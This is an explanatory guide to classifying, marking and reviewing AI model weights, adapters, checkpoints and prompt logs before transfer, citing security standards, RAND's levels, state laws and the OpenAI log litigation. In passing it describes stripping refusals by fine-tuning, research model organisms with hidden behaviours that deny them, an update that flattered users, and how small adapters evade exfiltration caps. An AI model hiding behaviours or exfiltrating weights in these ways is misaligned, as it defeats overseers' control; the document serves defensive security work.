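# Controlling the Transfer of AI Model Weights: Classification, Non-Transferable Marking and Review Before Release

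## Weights, adapters, prompt logs and what counts as a transfer

Controlling the transfer of AI model weights means deciding who may hold a copy of a model, or of the files people produce while building and testing one, and checking each copy before it goes out. It concerns the companies that train large models and the universities, evaluators and government institutes that modify those models for research. Much of it resembles the handling of classified papers or export-controlled goods, but a model is easier to copy. Someone can duplicate the file in minutes, and the owner may never learn where the duplicate went.

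### The files

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through long chains of multiplication and addition. Its weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training sets. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency that reported on open-weight models in 2024, says they "encode what a model has learned". Running the model also requires its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, but for most published models the architecture is public and its settings fit on a page, so whoever has the weights has, in practice, the model.

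A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at one moment. Engineers save checkpoints during training so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both recovery and debugging as reasons for saving them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses the word "snapshots". Early checkpoints can need more care than the finished model. Meta first trained Llama 3 on a huge body of text and added safety measures afterwards, during post-training, so a checkpoint from the end of the first stage has most of the model's knowledge but has not had any safety training.

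An adapter is a small file of learned changes that alters a base model's behaviour when someone loads the two together. A prompt log is a record of what people sent to a model and what it answered, with any metadata, such as times and account names. Logs accumulate routinely. According to the article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use its strongest models.

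### What a copy allows

A hosted service runs the model on machines the provider controls and sends users only the model's answers. The provider applies filters, checks accounts and records usage. A person who holds the weights can run the model without any of these measures.

Anyone who holds the weights can alter the model. NTIA lists fine-tuning (further training on new data), pruning, merging with other models and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision). These usually take far less skill and computing than training from scratch. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users can trivially switch off any filter outside the model. Fine-tuning can also undo the safeguards inside it. The paper counts thousands of open-weight text models tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Some hosted services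 also sell fine-tuning, and researchers have used one to strip a closed model's protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites that result, but adds that removing protections is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

The holder can also run the model unobserved. Hospitals and banks value this because their data never leaves the premises. But it also means the developer cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI co-wrote. The price of hardware limits misuse to some extent. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors for running Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at its original precision cost $300,000 or more, and Tse and colleagues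 expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. However, anyone can rent such machines by the hour, and smaller models need far fewer of them, so hardware is a weaker barrier than the purchase price suggests.

And the holder can copy the file on, with every one of these powers passing to the next person.

A prompt log contains no model, but it shows its reader other people's prompts and answers that the model may have given with its refusals switched off, which ordinary users of the service don't see. Logs can also serve as training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted hidden behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter model. In one version of their method, they trained it on 6,000 chat transcripts per behaviour, half showing the behaviour and half containing ordinary conversation. Another model had written the assistant's side of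 the transcripts, so the behaviour passed from one model to another through text alone. The researchers made those transcripts for this purpose, and an everyday log of the same length would probably pass on less of a behaviour.

### How small an adapter is

Most adapters for language models follow the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. A model keeps its weights in large tables, or matrices. A matrix W that takes d_in inputs and produces d_out outputs contains d_in × d_out numbers. Hu and colleagues leave W as it is and train two thin matrices beside it: A, with r rows and d_in columns, and B, with d_out rows and r columns. Their product has the same shape as W, and the altered model uses

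W′ = W + BA

The adapter adds r(d_in + d_out) numbers for each d_in by d_out matrix it changes, where the rank r is a small number that the trainer chooses. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the full matrix has about 67 million numbers and a rank-16 adapter has 262,144.

Llama 3 70B makes a convenient worked example. Meta gives it 80 layers, a model dimension of 8,192, a feed-forward dimension of 28,672, 64 attention heads and 8 key/value heads. A configuration file for the later Llama 3.3 70B on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, has the same dimensions and a head size of 128, so the key and value matrices each produce 8 × 128 = 1,024 outputs. Every layer has seven matrices of the kind that adapters usually change, called linear layers:

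| Matrix | d_in | d_out | d_in + d_out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Key | 8,192 | 1,024 | 9,216 |
| Value | 8,192 | 1,024 | 9,216 |
| Attention output | 8,192 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Feed-forward gate | 8,192 | 28,672 | 36,864 |
| Feed-forward up | 8,192 | 28,672 | 36,864 |
| Feed-forward down | 28,672 | 8,192 | 36,864 |
| Total per layer | | | 161,792 |

A rank-16 adapter over 80 layers has 161,792 × 16 × 80, or about 207 million, numbers. At 16 bits, each number takes two bytes, so the file is 414 MB. The full model has 70.6 billion numbers and takes up about 141 GB. At 1 MB per second, transferring the adapter takes about 7 minutes and transferring the full weights takes about 39 hours. A gigabit line running at full speed cuts those times to roughly 3 seconds and 19 minutes. A cap on outgoing traffic can give a security team a day or more to notice the theft of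 full weights, but almost no time to notice the theft of an adapter.

An adapter's size grows in proportion to its rank. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports four adapters for Google's Gemma 2 9B, the smallest with 4.5 million numbers at rank 4. The count doubles exactly each time the rank doubles, reaching 35.8 million at rank 32. Changing fewer matrices shrinks the file further. Hu and colleagues cut a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank 4 on the query and value matrices alone. Storing numbers at lower precision also reduces file size. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion numbers, far more than Llama 3 70B, but most of them take only 4.25 bits each, so the whole checkpoint is less than half the size of the Llama file at 16 bits. A rule that flags files above some number of gigabytes will therefore miss many adapters and can miss large models stored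 at low precision.

How useful an adapter is depends on who has the base model. If the base is open-weight, anyone can download it, so a recipient needs only the 414 MB adapter file. If only the developer has the base, the adapter is of very little use to anyone else. People can also merge the two by permanently adding BA to W. This produces a full-size file with no visible adapter, but anyone who has the original base can subtract it from the merged weights to recover the change. Any restriction on an adapter therefore has to cover the merged model too, or people could avoid the restriction by merging.

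### Custody and access

Custody means holding a copy of the weights, and access means using a model that someone else holds. (Solaiman and colleagues use "access" more broadly, for whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use what a developer has released.) Access can vary without any change of custody. For example, Anthropic's 2026 models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the general public gets Fable, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations get Mythos, with some of those safeguards relaxed. Both groups use the model without receiving a copy of the weights.

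A provider can withdraw access to a model it hosts. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page on the preceding versions, access to both stopped on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. If customers had held the weights, their copies would have kept running despite the directive.

Access can also be deep enough for serious testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluators who query versions of a model that do not refuse requests and read its raw reasoning, without taking a copy. When someone requests weights, it is therefore worth asking first whether access would be enough. However, Tse and colleagues note that some interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, needs the parameters themselves.

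### Four kinds of transfer

A transfer is the act of giving a copy of an artefact (any weights, checkpoint, adapter, log or dataset covered by the procedure) to someone outside the group cleared to hold it. Answering a user's question through a hosted service does not transfer the weights, but sending someone outside the group the log of that conversation does transfer the log.

| Kind of transfer | Who holds a copy afterwards | What the sender can still do |
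|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone who downloads it | Stop its own distribution |
| Copy to a named recipient | One person or organisation | Enforce an agreement, request deletion |
| Hosting on another company's machines | The hosting company | End the service, delete the hosted copy |
| Move to staff or offices in another country | The same organisation, under another country's law | Delete the copy, if it stayed on managed machines |

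Developers can publish weights without a website. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users share pieces of a file with one another without a central server. A developer can also limit the transfer to named recipients. NTIA gives the example of sharing weights with vetted researchers but not the public. After delivery, the safety of that copy depends on the recipient's security.

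A company that hosts a model has the weights on its disks, which is easy to overlook because customers get only access to the model. An organisation that says it hosts a model itself may also have the weights on another company's disks, since Solaiman and colleagues count rented cloud machines as self-hosting. Location also matters. Natural20's newsletter issue *mythos 5 just got released* reports that Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's and Google's clouds and charges 10% more to keep processing inside the United States, which suggests that ordinary requests may run elsewhere.

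Moving weights to another country counts as a transfer, even if no outsider receives them, because different laws apply there. Most IT systems will treat the move as an internal copy. US rules go further and can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States as a "deemed export".

### Why publication cannot be undone

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) had acknowledged at launch that the company could neither add mitigations nor revoke access if attackers fine-tuned the models for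 harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." Taking the file off a website stops new downloads from that website, but people who already have it can still share it elsewhere. The developer does not know who they are, so it could not confirm deletion even if all of them agreed to delete it. A corrected version protects only those who choose to install it.

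Casper and colleagues accept that withdrawing a model makes it much less accessible once companies stop serving it. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well a legal takedown works. But such measures mostly discourage casual users, and someone who wants the model for serious harm has a strong reason to keep a copy. Tse and colleagues also stress that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Refusing a harmless release causes a delay that may set back researchers who wanted the model, but a later decision can end it.

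### Artefacts with altered alignment

Some makers deliberately train artefacts to weaken, remove or distort a model's safety behaviour, usually for testing or research. These alignment-modified artefacts raise a more serious problem than other artefacts.

- A helpful-only model complies with requests and does not refuse harmful ones. Anthropic used such a version of Mythos 5.1 to measure how well the model could run an influence campaign.
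- A model organism has a known flaw that researchers put there in order to study it. *AuditBench* consists of 56 of them, with behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty that the models have learned not to admit. The researchers built them as rank-64 adapters. At that rank on all linear layers, the setting that *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used to replicate the work, an adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model comes to about 1.7 GB.
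- An adapter can remove refusals from a model that its developer trained to be safe. In 2023 researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

The definition of "alignment-modified" depends on intent, so it excludes some models that may answer a dangerous question just as readily as those it covers. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode safety behaviour by accident, and a checkpoint saved before post-training never had that behaviour. Transfer practices also differ. OpenAI made adversarially fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b to test its worst-case behaviour and kept them in-house, while Sheshadri and colleagues published all their model organisms so that others could practise finding hidden flaws.

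### The order of the procedure

1. List the artefacts and give each a classification level, which fixes who may hold it.
2. Classify prompt logs by their contents.
3. Identify alignment-modified artefacts and decide whether to bar their transfer.
4. Mark the barred artefacts non-transferable and enforce the mark.
5. Assess the uplift from anything still eligible to leave, meaning how much it raises someone's ability to cause serious harm.
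6. Check licences and rights.
7. Check export controls.
8. Approve or refuse the transfer, deliver what is approved, and follow it up.

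## Listing the artefacts and giving each a classification

The organisation first compiles a register of every artefact it holds, because it cannot restrict a file it has forgotten. It then assigns each entry a classification level.

### What the register records

An entry needs enough detail for a stranger to work out what the file is, where it came from and how to find every copy. This is how one might look for a fictional adapter:

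| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Research lead, with a named deputy | One person answers for the file |
| Base model | Llama 3.3 70B, with the hash of the exact copy | Links the adapter to its parent's level and licence |
| Training data | 6,000 chat transcripts, dataset D-32 | Shows whether secrets or personal data went in |
| Changes made | Rank-16 adapter, trained to flatter users and deny it | Reveals altered alignment |
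| Copies | Training cluster, evaluation server, encrypted backup | Lets the owner delete all of them |
| Hash | A 64-character value | Identifies the file under any name |
| Level and review date | Restricted, review in six months | Fixes who may hold it until the next review |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, and changing a single weight gives a different one. A security team can therefore scan its disks and compare the hash of each file with those in the register. But quantising a model, merging an adapter into it or saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash, so the scan should flag any model file whose hash isn't in the register.

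Forgotten checkpoints are the most likely gap in the list. Training software saves them automatically, and a run of 100,000 steps that saves every 1,000 leaves 100 of them. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that is about 14 TB of weights. The team uses the last one, and the other 99 stay on disk after the people who started the run have moved to other work. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model, and an early one may lack its safety training.

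ISO/IEC 27002 (2022), the guidance volume of the main international standards on information security, recommends two ways to keep an inventory accurate. Staff can regularly compare the list with what exists, or the system can force an update whenever someone installs, changes or removes an item. In a training run, the code that saves a checkpoint can also write its inventory entry. One entry can cover the whole run if it gives the number of checkpoints and a date for deleting them. ISO/IEC 27002 accepts that some short-lived items, such as temporary virtual machines, are not worth listing. Developers can leave out a checkpoint for this reason only if software deletes it soon after saving it.

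The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for companies that make general-purpose AI models, also calls for a secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store unreleased weights. This applies to models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The registry corresponds to the "copies" row above. A company that recorded only this information could find its files but could not tell which of them derive from a dangerous model.

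### Four ISO/IEC controls applied to a model file

The companion standard 27001, also from ISO/IEC (2022), contains the requirements that auditors check when they certify an organisation. Each organisation writes a statement of which controls it applies and why. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, marks all four controls below as applicable and implemented in its *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2025). ISO/IEC wrote the controls for information of every kind, so they need some interpretation when applied to a model.

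Control 5.9 requires an inventory that includes owners. A model file should have an owner as soon as training creates it or a partner delivers it, and should get a new one when that person leaves or changes jobs. The owner can hand daily care of the file to an engineer but remains accountable for it.

Control 5.12 requires classification by confidentiality, integrity, availability and the requirements of interested parties. Most discussion of weights concerns confidentiality, meaning who can read the file. Integrity also matters because an insider who can alter the weights could plant a hidden behaviour without stealing them. Availability is at risk when there is only one copy of a model that cost millions to train. The interested parties might include whoever licensed the base model and the people whose data went into it.

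ISO/IEC control 5.13 covers labels and advises putting them in a file's metadata so that other systems can read and act on them. Several formats for weights have a header with room for a label, but converting the file can drop the header, so the register has to serve as a fallback. ISO/IEC also describes systems that protect everything at the highest classification level they contain and add labels only at export. This suits a training cluster, where labelling each of a hundred checkpoints would be tedious and pointless. A drawback of labelling is that a thief can see which files are worth taking.

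Control 5.14 requires rules, procedures or agreements for transfers, both inside the organisation and with other parties. For weights, the guidance implies checking the recipient's identity, recording each person who has custody in transit, and agreeing on what the labels mean. ISO/IEC warns that two organisations can use similar names for different levels. For example, a university may let a whole department read a file marked "restricted" that the sender meant for three people.

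### Four levels and the questions that fix them

None of these controls prescribes particular levels. ISO/IEC's guidance offers an example with four, running from disclosure that causes no harm to disclosure that threatens the organisation's survival. It needs one change for AI models, because it measures harm to the owner. A leaked model could help a stranger attack a hospital while costing its developer very little. A scheme for models has to count harm to outsiders as well:

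| Level | Worst likely effect of a leak | Who may hold it | Storage and movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open | None beyond what the public can already do | Anyone, after approval to publish | Protect the official copy from tampering |
| 2. Internal | Minor embarrassment or disruption | Staff | Managed devices only |
| 3. Restricted | Serious harm to some people, or a significant commercial loss | Named people on one project | Encryption, with every copy in the register |
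| 4. Critical | Large-scale harm, or a threat to the organisation's survival | The smallest workable group | Designated servers, with an alert on any attempt to copy |

Four questions fix the level.

1. How much harm could someone do with the file? The answer should assume that its safeguards are gone. At this stage a rough estimate is enough, and a proper assessment of uplift comes before any release.
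2. What is it worth commercially? The cost of making it again is a reasonable guide. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in its study *Securing AI Model Weights*.
3. Does it contain secrets or personal data? Models can memorise passages of their training text and repeat them, so this covers what went into the model as well as the files beside it. (Prompt logs need rules of their own.)
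4. Can anyone already download an equal?

The owner answers each of the first three questions with a level from 1 to 4 and takes the highest. A "yes" to question 4 lowers the level for harm, and usually the level for commercial value, but it cannot lower the level for personal data. Suppose a hospital trains a public model on its patients' letters. An equally capable model is free to download, so the level for harm is 1, and the level for commercial value might be 2. The letters make the level for personal data 3, so the model is Restricted.

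An artefact's classification level does not give anyone permission to send it. All staff may hold an Internal file, but giving it to an outsider is still a transfer and goes through the later checks.

### How a derivative inherits its level

People constantly make new files from old ones, and assessing each from scratch would take more time than most teams have. A default rule avoids this. A derivative takes the highest level among its parents, its data and its own changes:

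L(derivative) = max{L(parents), L(data), L(changes)}

L(changes) is the level the modification would warrant by itself. Training a public model to stop refusing dangerous requests might rate a 3 even though the base model rates a 1. ISO/IEC guidance supports part of the rule, since it calls for protecting every copy to a level consistent with the original. But a derivative often adds to the original or leaves parts of it out, so the rule needs testing case by case.

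There is no reason to give a quantised copy of a model a lower classification than the original, and some reason to watch it more closely. A 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter model has nearly the same abilities as the 16-bit original but takes up only about 35 GB, so a thief copying 1 MB per second needs about 10 hours instead of 39.

A model made by merging a secret model with a public one should also be classified as secret, because the secret weights can be recovered from it. Suppose someone averages a secret model S with a public model P of the same shape, giving M = (S + P)/2. Anyone who obtains M can download P and compute S = 2M − P, which recovers the secret model apart from rounding errors.

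The rule sometimes classifies adapters too high. It correctly bases an adapter's level on the adapter's own data and changes when the base model is public. But if the base is Critical, every adapter becomes Critical, even one that only sets the format of dates. An adapter like that is of little use without the base, though its matrix shapes reveal the base model's layer sizes, which may be a trade secret. The owner can reasonably assign a lower level to the adapter on its own, provided that staff store it apart from the base and review its level if the base leaks.

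Distilled models are harder to classify. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". The student contains none of the teacher's weights and may be far weaker. If every student kept its teacher's level, a tiny model that sorts customer complaints would be Critical because a Critical model wrote its examples. Exempting all students would also be a mistake, because a student can learn both behaviour and skill from the teacher's text. RAND counts "mimicry" of the weights among the risks it studies, alongside theft and copying. A student should therefore inherit its teacher's level only until someone tests it and answers the four questions afresh.

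Evaluation results should likewise start at the tested model's classification level, and a reviewer can then lower the summary's level without lowering that of the transcripts. Developers publish tables of scores even for models they would never release, but the transcripts behind those scores may contain the dangerous answers in full, and notes on which prompts got past the refusals are useful to attackers. ISO/IEC guidance calls for an "appropriate" label on output from sensitive systems, so the label can differ from the source's.

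So the rule is firm where the derivative contains its parent or lets someone reconstruct it. Where only text has passed from one to the other, inheritance is a holding position until review. Applied to common cases, it gives these levels:

| Artefact | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered copy of a public open-weight model | Open | Anyone can download the same file |
| Final weights of an unreleased frontier model | Critical | High potential harm and very costly to make |
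| Checkpoint from before that model's safety training | Critical | Most of the same knowledge, with no refusals |
| 4-bit copy of the unreleased model | Critical | Nearly the same abilities in a quarter of the space |
| Average of the unreleased model and a public one | Critical | Subtraction recovers the unreleased model |
| Adapter that gives a public model a house style | Internal | Harmless change with slight commercial value |
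| Adapter that removes a public model's refusals | Restricted | The change raises harm, though a downloadable equal could lower the level |
| Public model trained on patients' letters | Restricted | The model may repeat personal data |
| Small complaint-sorting model distilled from the unreleased model | Critical until tested, then probably Internal | The teacher's level applies until someone measures the student |
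| Summary scores from tests of dangerous abilities | Internal after review | No weights and no dangerous answers |
| Transcripts from the same tests | Restricted or Critical | They may contain dangerous answers in full |

### Security levels for the place of storage

Each classification level also has to correspond to specific security measures. For frontier models, the common vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six national security officials. They sorted attackers into five classes by capability and estimated how feasible each method of attack was for each class. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, gives the number of distinct methods as 38 and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced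 state operations.

The study used this to derive five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with a preliminary benchmark of protective measures. According to *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, an SL1 system can withstand amateurs, SL3 addresses criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for an organisation that a state has made a priority target.

An organisation links a classification level, which describes a file, to a security level, which describes the defences around it. It may decide, for instance, that Critical weights can be stored only on systems that meet SL3 or better. The feasibility scores behind the security levels are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND also assumed that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes theft easier to notice, but adapters are much smaller.

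The study counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

RAND's levels have since spread into company policy and European guidance. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, more than double the earlier number. These frameworks set out the tests and protections a company intends to apply as its models improve. In *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, ailabwatch reported that Google DeepMind recommended protection ranging from roughly SL2 to roughly SL4 as its models reached higher capability thresholds, while Anthropic had its own standard, ASL-3, meant to stop most attackers from stealing weights. ailabwatch criticised DeepMind's levels for being only recommendations, without the detail or accountability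 that would make the plans credible.

If the speaker in the FAR.AI talk is right, adoption on paper is also ahead of practice. The speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but acknowledged that no company states its level publicly. A later RAND report extends the framework to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model. These are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, conversations and people's heads, while an organisation can keep its weights on a few secured servers. ISO/IEC 27001 is less specialised and remains the general certificate that an evaluator or a university is most likely to have.

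### What the law requires

California was the first US state to include the protection of weights in a frontier AI law. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived by AGORA, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

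The act sets no security standard but holds developers to their own promises, so a developer could comply by keeping modest promises or break the law by falling short of ambitious ones. Any classification scheme a developer puts in its framework therefore becomes binding. The word "unauthorized" also matters in practice, because a company cannot identify an unauthorised transfer unless it has recorded who was allowed to make one. The act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter of a frontier model that training adjusts. This arguably covers an adapter's numbers, but the act does not mention adapters.

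Sending a model to an outside evaluator is not "deployment" under the California act if evaluation is the main purpose, so it does not trigger the public report that the act requires before a new model is deployed. Illinois has a slightly wider exception that also covers research.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise repeats California's wording on weights. From January 1, 2027, when the act takes effect, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the whistleblower duties start on the same date. The framework duty begins on January 1, 2028. From then, developers must also pay for an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins'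 *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must assess internal controls and could reasonably ask for a register. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Few organisations are covered so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A university that adds adapters to public models will usually have duties under licences, contracts and privacy law instead.

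The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* describes its safety and security chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign the Code commit to naming the attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Besides the registry, the Code's security measures include alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption in storage and transit, and a check at least every six months on who and what has access. A company may use other measures instead if they achieve the same objectives. It must report how its protections meet its goal and how far they align with outside guidance, such as RAND's study, which the Code gives as an example. Following the Code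 does not prove compliance with the EU's AI Act.

The security commitment exempts a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Read literally, this exemption is narrower than question 4 in the four-level scheme, because a model that only equals a public one is still covered by the commitment. The glossary in *AI Act Documents* specifies that comparisons under this commitment concern a single version of a model. A company therefore has to test a helpful-only version or an early checkpoint separately, even if another version of the same model is exempt. The exemption depends only on capability, so an exempt model trained on confidential letters still belongs at level 3.

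For models it covers, the commitment lasts until the weights become publicly available for download or the company securely deletes them. A retired model whose weights remain on a backup tape still needs protection, so forgotten checkpoints are a compliance problem as well as a security one.

### Choosing between too high and too low, and when to downgrade

An organisation can lower a level that proves too high, but it cannot recall a file that got out because its level was too low. This favours a cautious default for new artefacts and is why the inheritance rule takes the highest level rather than an average.

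But too much caution causes problems that build up. ISO/IEC warns that over-classification leads to unnecessary controls and expense. In a research group, it can also make a colleague wait weeks for a harmless adapter, or prevent an outside evaluator from getting the file that would have exposed a flaw. People who see "Critical" on a date-formatting adapter learn to ignore the label. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, makes the related argument that security proposals for AI companies lead to more inertia when they ignore the cost of implementation.

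Classifying too many files as Critical also weakens security. If half the organisation's files are Critical, half the staff may need clearance to do their jobs, and the trusted group will no longer be small. The inheritance rule makes this more likely, because the maximum classification can rise from one generation of models to the next but can never fall. Without downgrades, most files will therefore end up near the top of the scale.

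The owner should review a level on the date in the register and whenever one of these things happens:

- The organisation publishes the artefact. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies after that, although the official copy still needs protection against tampering.
- A public model of equal ability appears, which changes the answer to question 4.
- Tests show that the artefact is less capable than its parent.
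- A secret expires. Deleting a confidential dataset is not enough to downgrade a model trained on it, because the model may have memorised parts of it.

A leak alone is a poor reason to downgrade a file's classification, because the stolen copy may have reached only a few people and continued protection keeps others from getting it. The file becomes Open in practice only when anyone can find it.

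Downgrading a parent does not automatically downgrade its descendants. For example, if a developer publishes a base model, an adapter that gives it a hidden flaw keeps the level that the adapter's own changes justify. The owner can use the register's base-model field to find every descendant and apply the rule to each again. Reviews can also raise a level, for example when new tools or further training make an old model more capable.

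The person who wants a downgrade should not be the one who approves it, in line with ISO/IEC's advice to separate the two roles. Moving a file from Critical to Restricted is fairly safe, since the organisation still has every copy and can reverse the decision. A move to Open that leads to publication cannot be reversed, so it needs the full transfer review. When nobody needs an artefact any more, deletion is better than a downgrade. The owner deletes every copy listed in the register, removes the entry from the live list and keeps a dated record of the deletion for auditors.

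## Classifying and sharing prompt logs

A prompt log's classification level depends on what people typed, so it can rise even when the model hasn't changed. One file can contain personal data, customers' secrets, hazardous answers from safety tests, and enough examples of a model's behaviour to train a copy. Under the inheritance rule, the whole file takes the level of its most sensitive line. But staff can remove a single conversation or sentence and send the rest, which they can't easily do with weights.

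A reasonable default is to treat every log as Restricted until someone classifies it, except that logs from tests of dangerous abilities start at the tested model's classification level. Each entry should record the exact model that answered, including any adapter and its base model. Otherwise, nobody can tell later which answers came from a model with altered alignment.

### Personal data and the limits of removing names

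The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about anyone who can be identified, whether or not a name appears. It does not cover anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, recalls three tests of anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Applied to a log, they work like this:

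- **Singling out.** A message that begins "as the only vet on the island" points to one person.
- **Linking.** If the log keeps account numbers, or replaces each with a consistent code, a reader can join forty dull conversations into a profile.
- **Inference.** Someone who asks about the dose of a particular drug has probably revealed a diagnosis.

A dataset that resists all three may count as anonymous. If it fails one, the regulators expect a thorough evaluation of the risk that people could be identified. They judge that risk by the means the holder or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use, taking into account cost, time, technology and other available information. An anonymous log can therefore become identifiable when a recipient acquires a customer list.

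Redaction software is good at finding names, email addresses and phone numbers. It is much worse at detecting that the vet's message could identify her, because no single word in it is an identifier. Replacing names with codes helps less than people expect, because the log is still personal data in the organisation's hands as long as it keeps the key.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Redaction can also remove too much, as it did in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted ChatGPT logs to find out how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations by November 14, 2025, or within a week of finishing the de-identification.

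OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that disclosure on this scale broke the requirement that demands for evidence be proportionate. Wang had accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she relied on three safeguards: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order governing how the parties could use the evidence. She also thought that conversations containing none of the publishers' work could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. District Judge Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026.

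By then OpenAI had delivered the logs with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put this at over a thousand per log and called the data "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed on January 22, but the News Plaintiffs (2026) complain in their motion for sanctions that it still hid their own names and web domains, which they needed to search for. An OpenAI engineer had estimated that de-identifying 20 million records would take three to four weeks, at a fifth of one person's time. Deciding what the software should remove was evidently much harder than running it.

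On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing books and news articles. Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) reports that the parties were to settle the privacy safeguards in a confidential conference. The total equals the combined size of two sets, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI had already de-identified for its own use.

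The publishers asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI had concealed those sets and had deleted billions of conversations despite an order to preserve them. OpenAI called the accusation of hiding evidence false and said the publishers were after users' private conversations that had nothing to do with the case (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). As of November 2, the publishers were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a trial, on the central question of fair use (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

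A court order can override a deletion schedule, so the person who runs the schedule must be able to stop it the same day. De-identified copies that a research team made for its own tests are also evidence and belong in the register. Wang approved disclosure to opposing lawyers under a protective order, but she did not find that the logs were anonymous enough to publish.

### When the model itself holds personal data

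If someone has already trained a model on a log, deleting the log may not remove the personal data it contained. The EDPB considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that a model trained on such data is not always anonymous, so regulators have to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant.

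Some models cannot be considered anonymous because of what they are designed to do. The EDPB's example is a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic that person's voice.

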